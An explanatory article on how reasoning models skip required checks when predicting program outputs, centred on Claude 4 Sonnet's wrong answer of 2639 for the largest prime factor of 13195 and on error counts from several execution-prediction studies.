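# Skipped checks in AI reasoning about algorithms

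## What is a skipped check?

Claude 4 Sonnet, a language model made by Anthropic, had to find the largest prime factor of 13195 and stopped at 2639. That number divides 13195 but is not prime (it equals 7 × 13 × 29), and the model never tested whether it was prime in its written reasoning. The right answer is 29. *Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces* (Abdollahi, Tasnia and colleagues, 2025) includes the case in a catalogue of the mistakes that models make when they simulate computer programs.

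A model skips a check when a program or argument needs a test at a particular point for its conclusion to follow, but the model's written reasoning neither carries out the test nor gives a reason why it is unnecessary.

### Reasoning models and execution prediction

A language model produces text piece by piece, each piece a likely continuation of the text so far. A reasoning model is a language model that developers have trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 are early examples. The written steps are called the reasoning trace, or chain of thought. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes chain of thought as a technique that can improve a model's accuracy and indicate how it arrived at its answer.

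*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) includes a typical reasoning trace. A model has to find the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm. It writes that it needs the third side, uses the Pythagorean theorem to get 25 + 144 = 169, takes the square root to get 13, and adds the three sides to get 30 cm.

Much of the evidence on skipped checks comes from execution prediction, the task of stating what a program returns on a given input without running it. *Reasoning Runtime Behavior of a Program with LLM* (2024) defines the task formally. The model receives a program P and an input X and has to generate the output, which researchers compare with the true output Y. A coding agent (a model plus software that runs code and feeds the results back) can get the answer by running P, so its score reflects the model and the software together. The tests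 in *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026) therefore switch off tools, retrieval and code execution to isolate what the model can work out from the source code alone.

The model has to follow the program it is given, including any faults. *Evaluating the Generalization Capabilities of Large Language Models on Code Reasoning* (2025) includes a prompt with the instruction to execute the program "exactly as written, even if it is incorrect or incomplete". So in this task the program determines which tests are necessary, even if a sensible programmer would have written it differently.

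### Loops, guards and early returns

A loop repeats a block of instructions. This one, in the programming language Python, adds up a list of numbers:

```
def total(numbers):
    s = 0
    for x in numbers:
        s = s + x
    return s
```

With the list 3, 5, 4 the variable `s` goes from 0 to 3, then 8, then 12, and the function returns 12.

A guard is a condition that must hold before a program takes a branch or leaves a loop. In the next function the guard is `x < 0`:

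```
def first_negative(numbers):
    for x in numbers:
        if x < 0:
            return x
    return None
```

On the list 4, −2, 7, −9, the function returns −2. It never reaches the 7 or the −9, because a `return` inside a loop ends the whole function at once. Programmers call this an early return.

Some loops run for as long as a condition holds:

```
def odd_part(n):
    while n % 2 == 0:
        n = n // 2
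    return n
```

Here `n % 2` is the remainder after dividing `n` by 2, and `n // 2` halves `n`. The loop ends only when `n` is odd. Starting from 40, the values are 40, 20, 10, 5, and the function returns 5. Suppose a trace reads "40, 20, 10, so the function returns 10". The halving is correct, but the trace skips one check by leaving the loop without testing whether 10 is odd.

### Primes and trial division

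A divisor of a whole number n is a whole number that goes into n with no remainder. A prime is a whole number greater than 1 whose only divisors are 1 and itself. A prime factor of n is a divisor of n that is prime. For example, 35 is a divisor of 70 but not a prime factor, because 35 = 5 × 7. The largest prime factor of 70 is 7.

Trial division finds factors by trying possible divisors one after another. It doesn't have to go all the way up to n. If n = a × b, then a and b cannot both be greater than the square root of n, so a number that splits into smaller factors always has one at or below its square root. Used as a test for primes, the method looks like this:

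```
def is_prime(n):
    if n < 2:
        return False
    d = 2
    while d * d <= n:
        if n % d == 0:
            return False
        d = d + 1
    return True
```

For 91, the function tries 2 through 6, finds that 7 leaves no remainder, and returns `False`. For 97, it tries every number from 2 to 9, stops because 10 × 10 is more than 97, and returns `True`. One divisor is enough to prove that a number is not prime, but to show that it is prime, the function must rule out every candidate up to the square root.

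### What makes a check required

Computer scientists show that a loop works correctly by using a loop invariant, a statement that is true before and after every pass. For the running sum above, the invariant is that `s` equals the sum of the numbers visited so far. It holds at the start, when `s` is 0 and the loop has visited nothing. Each pass visits one more number and adds it to `s`, so the statement stays true. When the loop ends, it has visited the whole list, so `s` is the total.

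That last step is as necessary to the argument as the others. After two iterations of the loop over 3, 5, 4, the invariant holds, but `s` is 8, which is not the answer.

In `is_prime`, the invariant is that no number from 2 up to `d − 1` divides `n`. The test `n % d == 0` keeps the invariant true as `d` grows, and the test `d * d <= n` determines when enough candidates have been ruled out. Both are required checks because "n is prime" does not follow if either is skipped.

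A trace need not spell out every check. Once it has established that 97 is odd, it can rule out 4, 6 and 8 by noting that their multiples are all even. The order of the search can also make a check unnecessary. Counting up from 2, the first divisor of 91 is 7, which needs no separate primality test because any smaller divisor of 7 would also divide 91 and would have been found earlier. Counting down from 69, the first divisor of 70 is 35, but the search so far doesn't show whether 35 is prime. A trace that lists 35 as a prime factor without testing it has therefore skipped a check, while one that accepts 7 after counting up has not.

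### Unsound arguments and wrong answers

An argument is unsound if its conclusion does not follow from its steps, even if the conclusion is true. For example, "97 is odd, so it is prime" gives the right answer, but the argument is unsound because the same reasoning would make 91 prime. A model can also give a wrong answer through an argument that has no gaps. If asked whether 97 is prime, it might misread 97 as 91, write that 91 = 7 × 13, and answer "not prime".

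Both occur in real traces. In one case from Abdollahi and colleagues, Google's Gemini model worked correctly through a program to the string "aaayyyaba" and then reported "aaayyyaab". *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) analyzed 10,734 traces and found that 50% to 69% of the correct answers, depending on the model, came with reasoning that fell below the study's quality threshold. The three models were small (7 to 8 billion parameters), the questions covered general knowledge, science and school arithmetic, and the study's definition of "flawed" reasoning includes much more than missing tests. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to how often a current reasoning model skips a check, but they do show that a correct answer can be weak evidence of a sound argument.

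### Required checks and self-checks

A self-check is a model's re-examination of a step or answer it has already written. Self-checks depend on how the particular model works, and a trace with no mistakes could omit them. It would still need the required checks, which are part of the algorithm or proof and which a person working by hand would also have to do.

Self-checks are much easier to spot in written reasoning than required checks. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Thinking Process of Reasoning Models*, had annotators sort 3,087 sentences from DeepSeek-R1's answers to school maths questions into seven types. "Verify" sentences judge correctness, such as "Let me double-check my calculations". "Implement" sentences carry out a planned step, such as putting x = 3 into an equation. A required check often looks like an "Implement" sentence. For example, "91 divided by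 7 is 13" has no "wait" or "let me check" to mark it as a check. Even GPT-4.1, the most accurate automatic labeller that Li and colleagues tried, often confused the two types.

Reasoning models often check their own work. In *Self-Verification Dilemma*, Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026) separate "rethinks", where a model changes its approach, from "rechecks", where it verifies an intermediate result it has already derived. They ran four reasoning models on four sets of maths problems and had GPT-5 label the steps. Together, these two kinds of reflective step often made up a third or more of the trace. For Qwen3-8B, roughly 40–58% of the reflective steps were rechecks, and about 85–95% of those rechecks only confirmed what the model had already written. These shares depend on GPT-5's judgement, and the recheck category may include some required checks, such as testing a candidate against a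 constraint. Still, the traces do not seem to lack checking in general.

A model can do a lot of self-checking and still skip the check that matters. In an invented example, a model writes, "70 = 2 × 35. Let me double-check: 2 × 35 is 70, yes. So the largest prime factor of 70 is 35." The model does check its work, correctly confirming the multiplication, but it doesn't check whether 35 is prime.

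Sometimes, though, a self-check finds the gap. *Attend to Your Own Thoughts* (2026) is a paper on compressing reasoning models by storing their internal numbers at very low precision. It shows one model trying to write a function for the largest prime factor. The code tries candidates up to the square root and keeps the last divisor it finds, which for 13195 would be 91, or 7 × 13. The model then interrupts itself, writes that the loop is "only collecting divisors, not proving primality", and considers testing each divisor for primality first.

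### Botched checks and unfaithful traces

Skipping a check is different from doing it incorrectly. Suppose two answers both wrongly conclude that 91 is prime. The first, "Not divisible by 2, 3 or 5, so prime", skips the test for 7. The second, "Not divisible by 2, 3 or 5, and 91 divided by 7 leaves 1, so prime", includes that test but gets the remainder wrong.

Abdollahi and colleagues separate such errors in a taxonomy of nine categories. They file the 2639 case under plausible but unsound reasoning that skips necessary checks or fails to verify facts. They classify arithmetic errors separately, as when Gemini calculated 2 + 3 + 1 + 4/2 as 9 instead of 8. They also classify wrongly evaluated guards separately, as when Gemini took two unequal elements of a sequence to be equal. Another category covers skipped statements, where a trace leaves out instructions such as the updates to a variable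 inside a loop. This category can overlap with skipped checks, because a trace that jumps over several passes of a loop leaves out both updates and guards.

Faulty steps and missing steps respond differently to repair. A calculator will correct a wrong remainder, but it can't help with a division that the model never attempts. *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (2026) describes a method that merges many traces for the same question. Merging removes a faulty step because most of the other traces don't contain it, but it restores a missing step only if enough of them do. It should therefore be of little use where a model skips the same check nearly every time.

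Everything so far concerns the text of the trace. Researchers use a separate term, faithfulness, for whether that text reflects how the model actually reached its answer. Barez and colleagues call a trace faithful if it identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they guided the model's decision. In one of their examples of an unfaithful trace, the model calculates the long side of a right triangle as 16 when it should be 13, then uses 13 without comment when it adds up the three sides. The perimeter is correct, so the 13 must have come from something other than the written steps.

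A faithful trace can still be unsound. Barez and colleagues want both properties, but they grant that a model can reason incorrectly, in which case an accurate record of its reasoning will contain the mistake. "Faithful" has a different meaning in *GRACE* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning over supplied documents, where a step is unfaithful if it departs from the supplied text. Of the traces with at least one such step, 49.5% still reached the correct answer, but this figure doesn't directly measure what happened inside the model.

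A skipped check is a gap in the trace. The trace alone cannot show that the model never performed the test internally, and the model might also have recalled from its training data that a number is prime. These explanations are hard to defend for 2639, because a correct test would have found the divisor 7 and the model would have had no reason to stop.

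## What went wrong in the largest-prime-factor case?

HumanEval is a set of small Python problems for testing how well language models write code. Abdollahi and colleagues took the reference solutions from an extended version, HumanEval+, and asked models to predict what those programs return. The 2639 answer was Claude 4 Sonnet's prediction for problem 59.

The paper describes the error in three sentences, and the full trace is in the online materials. According to the paper, the loop "stopped early at 2639", but this doesn't show whether Claude 4 Sonnet declared 2639 prime without testing it or never considered whether it was prime. Either would be a skipped check, and the prompt had told the models to consider branches and loops explicitly.

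The input, 13195, is one of two examples in the description of HumanEval problem 59, which gives the answer as 29. A model could have answered correctly from memory alone.

The account also mistakenly describes 13194 as divisible by 2639, but that division leaves a remainder of 2638. The number meant is 13195, which is 5 × 2639. This small slip is useful because 13194 is n − 1, where a loop counting down from n would probably start.

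### A reconstruction of the program

The paper does not print the program, and the original HumanEval solution doesn't fit the description of the error. That solution counts up from 2 to n and keeps the largest number that divides n and passes a primality test called `is_prime`. It returns the result only after the loop has finished, so nothing in the program would make a simulation stop at 2639. Skipping `is_prime` would give 13195 rather than 2639, because the loop includes n, which divides itself.

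A second error on the same problem gives a better idea of the program, which counts down and stops before 0. Abdollahi and colleagues quote its loop as `for i in range(-11, 0, -1)`. In Python, `range(a, b, -1)` counts down from `a` and stops before it reaches `b`. Since −11 is already below 0, the loop never runs, but Claude 4 Sonnet listed the values from −11 up to −1. Abdollahi and colleagues classify this mistake about the loop's direction as an indexing error. If the loop starts at n − 1, the input in that case was −10, and for 13195 the starting value is 13194.

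The program was therefore probably something like this:

```
def largest_prime_factor(n):
    for i in range(n - 1, 0, -1):
        if n % i == 0 and is_prime(i):
            return i
```

This is a reconstruction, so the actual HumanEval+ program may run the two tests in the opposite order or look up primes in a prebuilt table. Neither difference would change the number the program returns. Starting below n is safe because the problem description allows the programmer to assume that n is not prime.

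### What the guard does at each divisor

The countdown reaches eleven divisors of 13195 (5 × 7 × 13 × 29) before the answer. The outcome at those divisors depends on `is_prime`, while the guard fails at every other number along the way because `n % i` is not 0. The table assumes the trial-division version of `is_prime` given earlier.

| Divisor `i` | Prime factors | What `is_prime(i)` finds | Outcome |
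|---|---|---|---|
| 2639 | 7 × 13 × 29 | 7 divides it | loop continues |
| 1885 | 5 × 13 × 29 | 5 divides it | loop continues |
| 1015 | 5 × 7 × 29 | 5 divides it | loop continues |
| 455 | 5 × 7 × 13 | 5 divides it | loop continues |
| 377 | 13 × 29 | 13 divides it | loop continues |
| 203 | 7 × 29 | 7 divides it | loop continues |
| 145 | 5 × 29 | 5 divides it | loop continues |
| 91 | 7 × 13 | 7 divides it | loop continues |
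| 65 | 5 × 13 | 5 divides it | loop continues |
| 35 | 5 × 7 | 5 divides it | loop continues |
| 29 | 29 | 2, 3, 4 and 5 leave remainders | returns 29 |

Claude 4 Sonnet stopped at the first of the ten composite divisors that the simulation has to reject. Skipping the primality test at any of them gives a wrong answer.

This loop is too long to write out in full, but a trace can justify jumping straight to 2639 with a short argument. If any of the 10,555 numbers from 13194 down to 2640 divided 13195, the quotient would be 2, 3 or 4, and none of those divides 13195.

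That argument also shortens the next test. A number that doesn't divide 13195 can't divide 2639 either, so 2, 3, 4 and 6 are already ruled out. A model that had reasoned this way would need only two more divisions, by 5 and by 7, to find that 2639 is composite.

### The same loop without the guard

Without `is_prime(i)`, the loop is a correct program for a different problem, finding the largest divisor of n that is smaller than n. HumanEval includes that problem as number 24, and the solution is nearly the same loop:

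```
for i in reversed(range(n)):
    if n % i == 0:
        return i
```

Given 13195, this returns 2639. Claude 4 Sonnet's answer to problem 59 was the correct output for problem 24, and the resemblance between the two problems may have contributed to the mistake.

On some inputs the two programs agree. Divisors come in pairs that multiply to n, such as 5 and 2639, so the largest divisor below n is always n divided by its smallest prime factor. That number, the cofactor, is prime only if n is a product of exactly two primes. For 15 = 3 × 5, the loop without the guard returns 5, which is correct. The description and tests for problem 59 use six inputs in all, and on the other five the unguarded loop goes wrong:

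| Input | Largest prime factor | Result without the guard |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 5 | 5 |
| 27 | 3 | 9 |
| 63 | 7 | 21 |
| 330 | 11 | 165 |
| 2048 | 2 | 1024 |
| 13195 | 29 | 2639 |

A model that skipped the test every time would still get 15 right, and anyone grading only the answer would miss the gap.

### Why the direction of the search matters

What held for 91 and its divisor 7 holds for every n: counting up from 2, the first divisor is always prime. The proof takes two lines:

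1. Let d be the smallest divisor of n that is greater than 1.
2. If d were a × b, with a and b both greater than 1, then a would be a smaller divisor of n, which is impossible.

Counting down has no such guarantee. The useful invariant is that no number between the current `i` and n is a prime factor of n. When the loop stops at `i`, this rules out any larger answer, but it doesn't show that `i` itself is prime, so the `is_prime(i)` check is needed.

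Counting up guarantees only that the first divisor found is prime. If the search continues through the divisors of 13195, it finds 5, 7, 13 and 29, and then 35, which is composite. This is why the original solution to problem 59 needs `is_prime` even though it counts up.

A program can extend the guarantee to later factors by dividing out each factor as soon as it finds one. After finding 5, it continues with 13195 ÷ 5 = 2639. The next divisor it finds is 7, the smallest divisor of 2639, so 7 is prime by the same two-line proof. Dividing by 7 leaves 377, the next divisor is 13, and 29 remains. HumanEval problem 25 asks for all the prime factors of a number, and its solution has no primality test because it uses this method.

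### When the cofactor must be prime

There are also cases in which a countdown can stop at the first divisor without testing it. Weisstein, in *Direct Search Factorization*, gives a condition: if the smallest prime factor p of a composite number n is greater than the cube root of n, the cofactor n ÷ p must be prime. To see why, suppose the cofactor were a × b, with a and b both greater than 1. Neither could be smaller than p, because p is the smallest prime factor of n. Then

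n = p × a × b ≥ p × p × p > n,

which is a contradiction.

For example, 13021 is 29 × 449. Its cube root is about 23.5, so its smallest prime factor, 29, meets the condition. A trace that counts down to 449 has already ruled out every divisor from 2 to 28, so citing the condition would be enough to justify returning 449 without a separate test.

The smallest prime factor of 13195 is 5, far below the cube root of about 23.6, so the condition fails. The cofactor can still be prime when the condition fails, as in 202 = 2 × 101, but the size of p doesn't prove that it is. The program has to test the cofactor or rely on some other argument.

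### Another route to 2639

A model could also have reached 2639 by counting up. It would find 5, divide it out, assume that the remaining 2639 was prime, and report it as the larger of the two. Both routes give the same wrong answer. The evidence for the countdown is the quoted `range`, the starting value of 13194, and the remark that the loop stopped early. But a model can depart from the program it is supposed to simulate, so only the full trace would show which route Claude 4 Sonnet took.

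Either way, the missing fact is whether 2639 is prime, but the repair differs. If the model is counting down, it should reject 2639 and move on to 1885. If it is counting up, it should keep 2639 and continue dividing, which gives the factors 7, 13 and finally 29 in a few more steps.

### A version with a machine-checked proof

So far, dividing out factors has worked on examples. A general proof has to show when the program may stop and treat what remains as prime. One such proof exists in Lean, a programming language in which people can also write mathematical proofs for the software to check. Lean's package registry lists a collection of hand-written HumanEval solutions with proofs of this kind, and HumanEvalLean, as the collection is called, includes a function named `largestPrimeFactor`. Translated into Python, and without the special case for n = 0, it looks like this:

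```
def largest_prime_factor(n):
    m = n
    recent = 1
    for d in range(2, n + 1):
        if d * d > m:
            return max(recent, m)
        if m % d == 0:
            recent = d
            while m % d == 0:
                m = m // d
    return recent
```

The variable `m` holds what remains of n after the divisions so far, and `recent` holds the last factor found. The inner loop removes every copy of a factor, so 27 goes straight from 27 to 1 when `d` is 3. The function never calls `is_prime`. On 13195 it runs as follows:

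| `d` | `m` before | `d * d` | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 4 | 13195 | 4, 9, 16 | no division |
| 5 | 13195 | 25 | `recent` becomes 5, `m` becomes 2639 |
| 6 | 2639 | 36 | no division |
| 7 | 2639 | 49 | `recent` becomes 7, `m` becomes 377 |
| 8 to 12 | 377 | 64 to 144 | no division |
| 13 | 377 | 169 | `recent` becomes 13, `m` becomes 29 |
| 14 | 29 | 196 | returns the larger of 13 and 29 |

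That is 13 passes through the loop, compared with 13,166 for the countdown.

The file runs the function on five of the inputs above, including 13195, but its proof covers every n greater than 1. One theorem states that the result divides n. A second states that the result is prime and that no prime factor of n is larger.

To prove the second theorem, the programmer supplies an invariant for the loop. The invariant in HumanEvalLean has four parts, which hold whenever the loop is about to try a new `d`:

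- `recent` is smaller than `d`.
- `m` divides n.
- If the loop has divided anything out, `recent` is the largest prime factor of n ÷ `m`, the part already removed. Otherwise `recent` is 1.
- Every divisor of `m` other than 1 is at least `d`.

The last part ensures that each new factor is prime. If `d` divides `m` and had a smaller divisor greater than 1, that divisor would also divide `m`, which the invariant rules out. This is the same argument as the two-line proof, applied at every pass.

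The invariant alone doesn't make `m` prime, though. Just after the function divides out 5, `d` is 6 and `m` is 2639, which is composite. All four parts of the invariant still hold, since 5 is smaller than 6, 2639 divides 13195, 5 is the largest prime factor of the part removed, and the smallest divisor of 2639 apart from 1 is 7. A program that returned `m` at this point would make the mistake in question.

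### What the early return has to prove

The stopping rule supplies the missing fact. The function returns early only when `d * d` is greater than `m`. Every divisor of `m` other than 1 is at least `d`, so a composite `m` would be at least `d * d`. Since `m` is smaller than that, it is either prime or 1.

An early return needs this separate treatment because the function ends before the loop has finished. In the proof tool described in Lean's *Verifying Imperative Programs Using mvcgen*, the programmer writes one statement that must hold while the loop continues and another that must hold if it returns early. The tutorial's example is a function that searches a list for duplicates and returns `false` as soon as it finds one. The proof has to show that the elements seen so far are all different as long as the loop continues, and that the list contains a duplicate if the function returns early.

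For `largestPrimeFactor`, the statement at the early return is that the returned number is prime and that no prime factor of n exceeds it. There are two cases:

- If `m` is 1, the loop has divided out all of n. The function returns `recent`, which the invariant already identifies as the largest prime factor of the part removed. With 27, for example, `recent` is 3.
- If `m` is greater than 1, it is prime by the argument from the stopping rule. It is also larger than `recent`, because it is at least `d` and `recent` is smaller than `d`. Any prime factor of n divides either `m` or n ÷ `m`. The only prime that divides `m` is `m` itself, and those that divide n ÷ `m` are no larger than `recent`. So `m` is the largest.

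In the run on 13195, the second case applies when `d` is 14 and `m` is 29. Any divisor of 29 other than 1 must be at least 14, and two such divisors would multiply to at least 196. The function can therefore return 29 without dividing it by 2, 3 or 5, because earlier passes ruled out all three. Neither 2 nor 3 divides 13195, so neither can divide 29, and the function removed every factor of 5 before it reached 29.

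The stopping rule also explains where the cube root came from. After a program divides n by its smallest prime factor p once, n ÷ p remains. Requiring p × p to be greater than n ÷ p is the same as requiring p × p × p to be greater than n, which is Weisstein's condition. For 13195, p × p is 25 and n ÷ p is 2639, so the program has to continue.

If someone changed the function to return right after the first factor, the theorem would be false, with 13195 as a counterexample, and Lean could not accept a proof of it. In a written trace, however, a model can give "2639" as its answer whether or not the preceding steps support it. A trace can safely omit a test only when an invariant already implies the result. At 29, the function's invariant and stopping rule together imply that the number is prime. When the countdown reaches 2639, its invariant covers only larger numbers, so the trace still needs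 the primality test.

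## How often do models skip checks when they simulate programs?

As far as anyone has counted, models don't often skip checks when they simulate programs. Abdollahi and colleagues collected 17,080 predictions on valid inputs and put 99 of them, about 0.6%, in the category that includes the 2639 case. The true rate could be lower, because the category also covers other logical mistakes, or higher, because nobody labelled the traces that ended in a correct answer.

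### How the study worked

Abdollahi and colleagues used 427 Python programs. They took all 164 solutions in HumanEval+ and 263 programs for medium and hard problems in LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems. The programs were short, averaging 8 lines in the HumanEval+ set and 12 in the LiveCodeBench set.

Each program came with twelve inputs. Five were ordinary test cases and five were edge cases, such as an empty string or the largest number the problem allows. The other two were invalid, such as text where the program needs a number, and the model only had to recognize that they were invalid. Four reasoning models (DeepSeek-R1, OpenAI's o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 4 Sonnet) worked through each program with each of its inputs, which gave 20,496 predictions. The researchers then ran the programs to get the true results.

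Accuracy ranged from 85% to 98%, depending on the model, the benchmark and the type of input. The models made 1,424 wrong predictions on regular and edge inputs, an error rate of 8.3%. Of these, 921 were on edge inputs and 503 on regular inputs.

Three authors independently read the traces behind the wrong predictions. They marked the statement where each trace first departed from the real execution and wrote down why the reasoning as a whole had failed. Three other authors reviewed the labels, and the group settled disagreements by discussion. All six then grouped similar failures and refined the groups into nine categories.

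### What the annotators found

The counts below combine regular and edge inputs for all four models.

| Category | HumanEval+ | LiveCodeBench | Total | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computation errors | 189 | 481 | 670 | 47.9% |
| Indexing errors | 38 | 89 | 127 | 9.1% |
| Misreporting the final output | 63 | 53 | 116 | 8.3% |
| Skipping statements | 50 | 63 | 113 | 8.1% |
| Lack of fact verification/logic following | 17 | 82 | 99 | 7.1% |
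| Misreading the input | 50 | 47 | 97 | 6.9% |
| Control flow errors | 12 | 77 | 89 | 6.4% |
| Misjudging built-in functions | 45 | 10 | 55 | 3.9% |
| Hallucination | 23 | 11 | 34 | 2.4% |

These add up to 1,400, which is 24 fewer than the number of wrong predictions. The paper doesn't explain the difference, but it is too small to matter here.

Computation errors were nearly seven times as common as failures of verification or logic. Even if every "skipping statements" case involved a missing test, the two categories would total 212 failures, or 1.2% of the predictions.

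Errors in the verification category were three times as common on LiveCodeBench as on HumanEval+, at 0.78% of predictions compared with 0.26%. LiveCodeBench had 31 cases with regular inputs and 51 with edge inputs, while HumanEval+ had 5 and 12. The overall error rates were close, at 8.7% and 7.7%, so the contest problems in LiveCodeBench changed the kind of mistake models made more than how often they made mistakes.

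Claude 4 Sonnet's 2639 answer isn't typical of its failures. Only 19 of its 437 labelled failures were in this category, compared with 32 of 418 for DeepSeek-R1 and 29 of 308 for Gemini. But Claude 4 Sonnet accounted for 60 of the 113 skipped-statement cases.

### What the counts leave out

The largest gap in the count is that the annotators did not label traces for the 15,656 correct predictions on regular and edge inputs. They would therefore have missed any case where a model skipped a primality test but still got the right answer, as can happen with the input 15. If 1% of these predictions involved a skipped check, that would add about 157 cases, more than the 99 in the table.

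The category also covers both failing to test a fact, as with 2639, and testing everything but then drawing a conclusion that doesn't follow. The paper gives one example for the whole category and no separate counts, so the number of skipped checks among the 99 is unknown. Since the category totals nearly match the number of wrong predictions, each trace apparently got only one label. A trace with both a skipped check and an arithmetic slip could have been counted under computation errors.

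The labels are also the annotators' interpretations of what went wrong. To show that a missing test caused a wrong answer, someone would have to supply the test and see whether the answer changed. Abdollahi and colleagues tried this kind of repair, but only for computation errors.

The identity of one of the four models is also unclear. The paper calls the OpenAI model o4-mini in its description of the experiment, but GPT-4o in the results and GPT-4o mini in the tool experiment. These are different models, and only o4-mini is a reasoning model. This uncertainty affects 19 of the 99 cases.

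### A task that exposes harmless omissions

The unread traces matter because a model can skip a test and still predict the right output. For an older experiment in *CoCoNUT*, Beger and Dutta (2025) asked models to list, in order, the number of every line that a program executes. If a model skips a test, the test's line is missing from the list.

HumanEval problem 56 asks whether a string of angle brackets is balanced. The solution keeps track of how many brackets are open. This version differs from it only in notation:

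```
depth = 0
for symbol in text:
    if symbol == "<":
        depth = depth + 1
    else:
        depth = depth - 1
    if depth < 0:
        return False
return depth == 0
```

On one test input, six of nine models made the same first mistake. They evaluated `if symbol == "<"` correctly, then went on to the next bracket without evaluating `if depth < 0`. This happened mostly when `depth` was zero or more, so the skipped test would have been false and the loop would have continued anyway.

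A simulation without that test still gives the right answer for the string `<<>>`, because `depth` never falls below zero, but it gives the wrong answer for `><`. The first bracket takes `depth` to −1, so the function should return `False` at once. Without the test, the second bracket brings `depth` back to 0 and the simulation returns `True`.

Beger and Dutta also read ten randomly chosen traces from each of the nine models. Of these 90 traces, 23% were correct. In 16%, the model skipped statements, and Beger and Dutta put the missing depth check in this category. In another 8%, the model entered the body of a conditional without evaluating its condition, and in 4% it left a loop too early.

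Those shares are far above 0.6%, but they can't be used to estimate the share for current models. The models in the experiment, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, date from 2024 and had trouble with the task in general. The best of them, Gemini 1.5 Pro, listed the lines correctly on every test for only 47% of the programs. Its accuracy fell from 94% on the shortest runs to 2% on runs of more than 40 lines. The task also didn't let a model argue that a test was unnecessary.

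### A skipped condition in real-world code

A newer case comes from Liu, Ghazanfari and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Code Reasoning Abilities of Large Language Models Under Real-World Settings*. They took functions from widely used Python projects as well as from older benchmarks. One function receives two values, `p` and `q`, and begins with a guard that joins four conditions with `or`:

1. `p` is infinite.
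2. `q` is infinite.
3. `p` is `nan`.
4. `q` is `nan`.

If any of the conditions is true, the function immediately returns `nan` ("not a number"), a value that programs use for undefined results. Python tests conditions joined by `or` in order until one is true, so after a false condition it must still test the next.

In the test, `p` was `nan` and `q` was 5. The guard's third condition was true for these inputs, so the function should have returned `nan` regardless of the result of the infinity check. Gemini-3-Pro treated `p` as finite and the whole guard as false, without evaluating the last two conditions. It then worked through the rest of the function and predicted `None`.

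In this trace, the model mentions a check for `nan` but doesn't carry it out. A reader skimming for evidence of checking could easily think the model had done it.

Liu and colleagues call this kind of mistake incomplete predicate reasoning, one of 18 failure categories they drew up after reading 400 failed traces. They don't give its frequency. They count 811 output-prediction failures under "conditional statements", but they assigned failures to that group by the complexity of the program, before reading any traces. The count therefore includes every failure on a program with complicated conditions, whatever the cause.

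### Complex source code and long runs

In the data from Abdollahi and colleagues, failed programs were less complex on average than solved ones. Their cyclomatic complexity, a measure of how many independent routes the branches create through a program, averaged 2.78, compared with 4.10 for solved programs. This difference is very unlikely to have arisen by chance. Failed and solved programs did not differ significantly in length, averaging 11.7 and 10.6 lines respectively.

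Liu and colleagues found instead that models predicted outputs less accurately on more complex problems. They divided 500 problems equally into simpler and more complex ones, using nine measures that included cyclomatic complexity. They then tested five models, each in one version with more reasoning and one with less. Average accuracy was 72% on the simpler half and 36% on the complex half. Gemini-3-Pro did best, with 78% and 44%.

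They also asked the models which branches a program would take. On average, the models got every branch right in 72% of the simpler problems and 23% of the complex ones. This test is more relevant to skipped guards, but a wrong answer could come from misjudging a condition as easily as from skipping it.

The two studies cover different ranges of program complexity. Liu and colleagues either put problems from older benchmarks, including HumanEval, in their simpler group or excluded them as borderline. Their complex group consists of real-world code with custom data types and functions that call other functions. Among the benchmark programs, which span a narrower range, something other than the number of branches probably determines which ones models fail to simulate correctly.

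One candidate is the length of the run. Cyclomatic complexity depends only on the source code, so a loop counts the same whether it runs twice or thousands of times. The largest-prime-factor program is simple by this measure, but the reconstructed countdown needs 13,166 passes.

*How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (Spiess, Devanbu and Barr, 2026) counted the decisions made while a program runs. A loop that repeats twice and tests two conditions each time involves six decisions, because each pass also requires a decision to continue. Across 14 models, average accuracy was 59% on runs with at most one decision and 34% on runs with more than 27.

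The relationship between more decisions and worse results was weak for individual predictions, and Gemini 3 Pro did slightly better on runs with more decisions. The trend also isn't specific evidence of skipped checks, because more decisions give a model more chances to make any kind of mistake.

### Changed inputs and rewritten programs

In that study, Spiess and colleagues mainly tested whether a model that predicts one output correctly can still do so when the input or the program changes slightly. They used CRUXEval, a benchmark of 800 generated Python functions, each 3 to 13 lines long. They selected 684 functions for which they could make ten new inputs by slightly changing the original input.

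| Model | Original input | New inputs | Programs with every prediction correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.1% | 99.4% | 97.2% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 96.8% | 96.6% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 99.1% | 79.6% | 56.1% |
| Nemotron 14B (best open model) | 67.3% | 65.1% | 33.5% |

GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro looked equally good on the original inputs. On the new inputs, GPT-5.2 made at least one mistake on nearly half of the programs. Its score also fell from 99% to about 76% when the researchers kept the inputs but rewrote the code without changing its meaning, such as by renaming variables or turning a `for` loop into a `while` loop. Gemini 3 Pro stayed at 96% or higher.

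Part of GPT-5.2's original score may have come from memory. When Spiess and colleagues reworded the prompt, its accuracy on the original inputs fell to 76.2%, almost the same as its 76.0% on the new ones. If the model had been working through the functions, rewording the prompt should not have removed its advantage on the familiar inputs. *Code Simulation as a Proxy for High-order Tasks in Large Language Models* (2025) had already reported that memorization hurts code simulation even in the strongest models, which seem to rely heavily on recognizing patterns.

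The settings could also explain some of the gap. Spiess and colleagues left the commercial models on their default settings and used a prompt that forbade any output beyond the answer. If those defaults let one model reason for longer than another, the comparison is uneven. That might be why the small GPT-5 Nano did better than GPT-5.2, although Spiess and colleagues suggest that compression made the smaller model more robust.

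In the same study, some of the new inputs made a program crash, for example by asking for the fifth item of a three-item list. To predict this crash, a model has to check whether the item exists, even though no line of the program explicitly tests for it. GPT-5.2 named the right error in only 15% of these cases, but in 81% after the researchers added an instruction about errors and an example to the prompt. Gemini 3 Pro went from 49% to 98%.

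The models could evidently recognize most of these errors when the prompt mentioned them. But the original prompt asked for a value, so a model might have noticed the error and given a value anyway. Without the traces, this is indistinguishable from a skipped check.

### Omitted steps in long procedures

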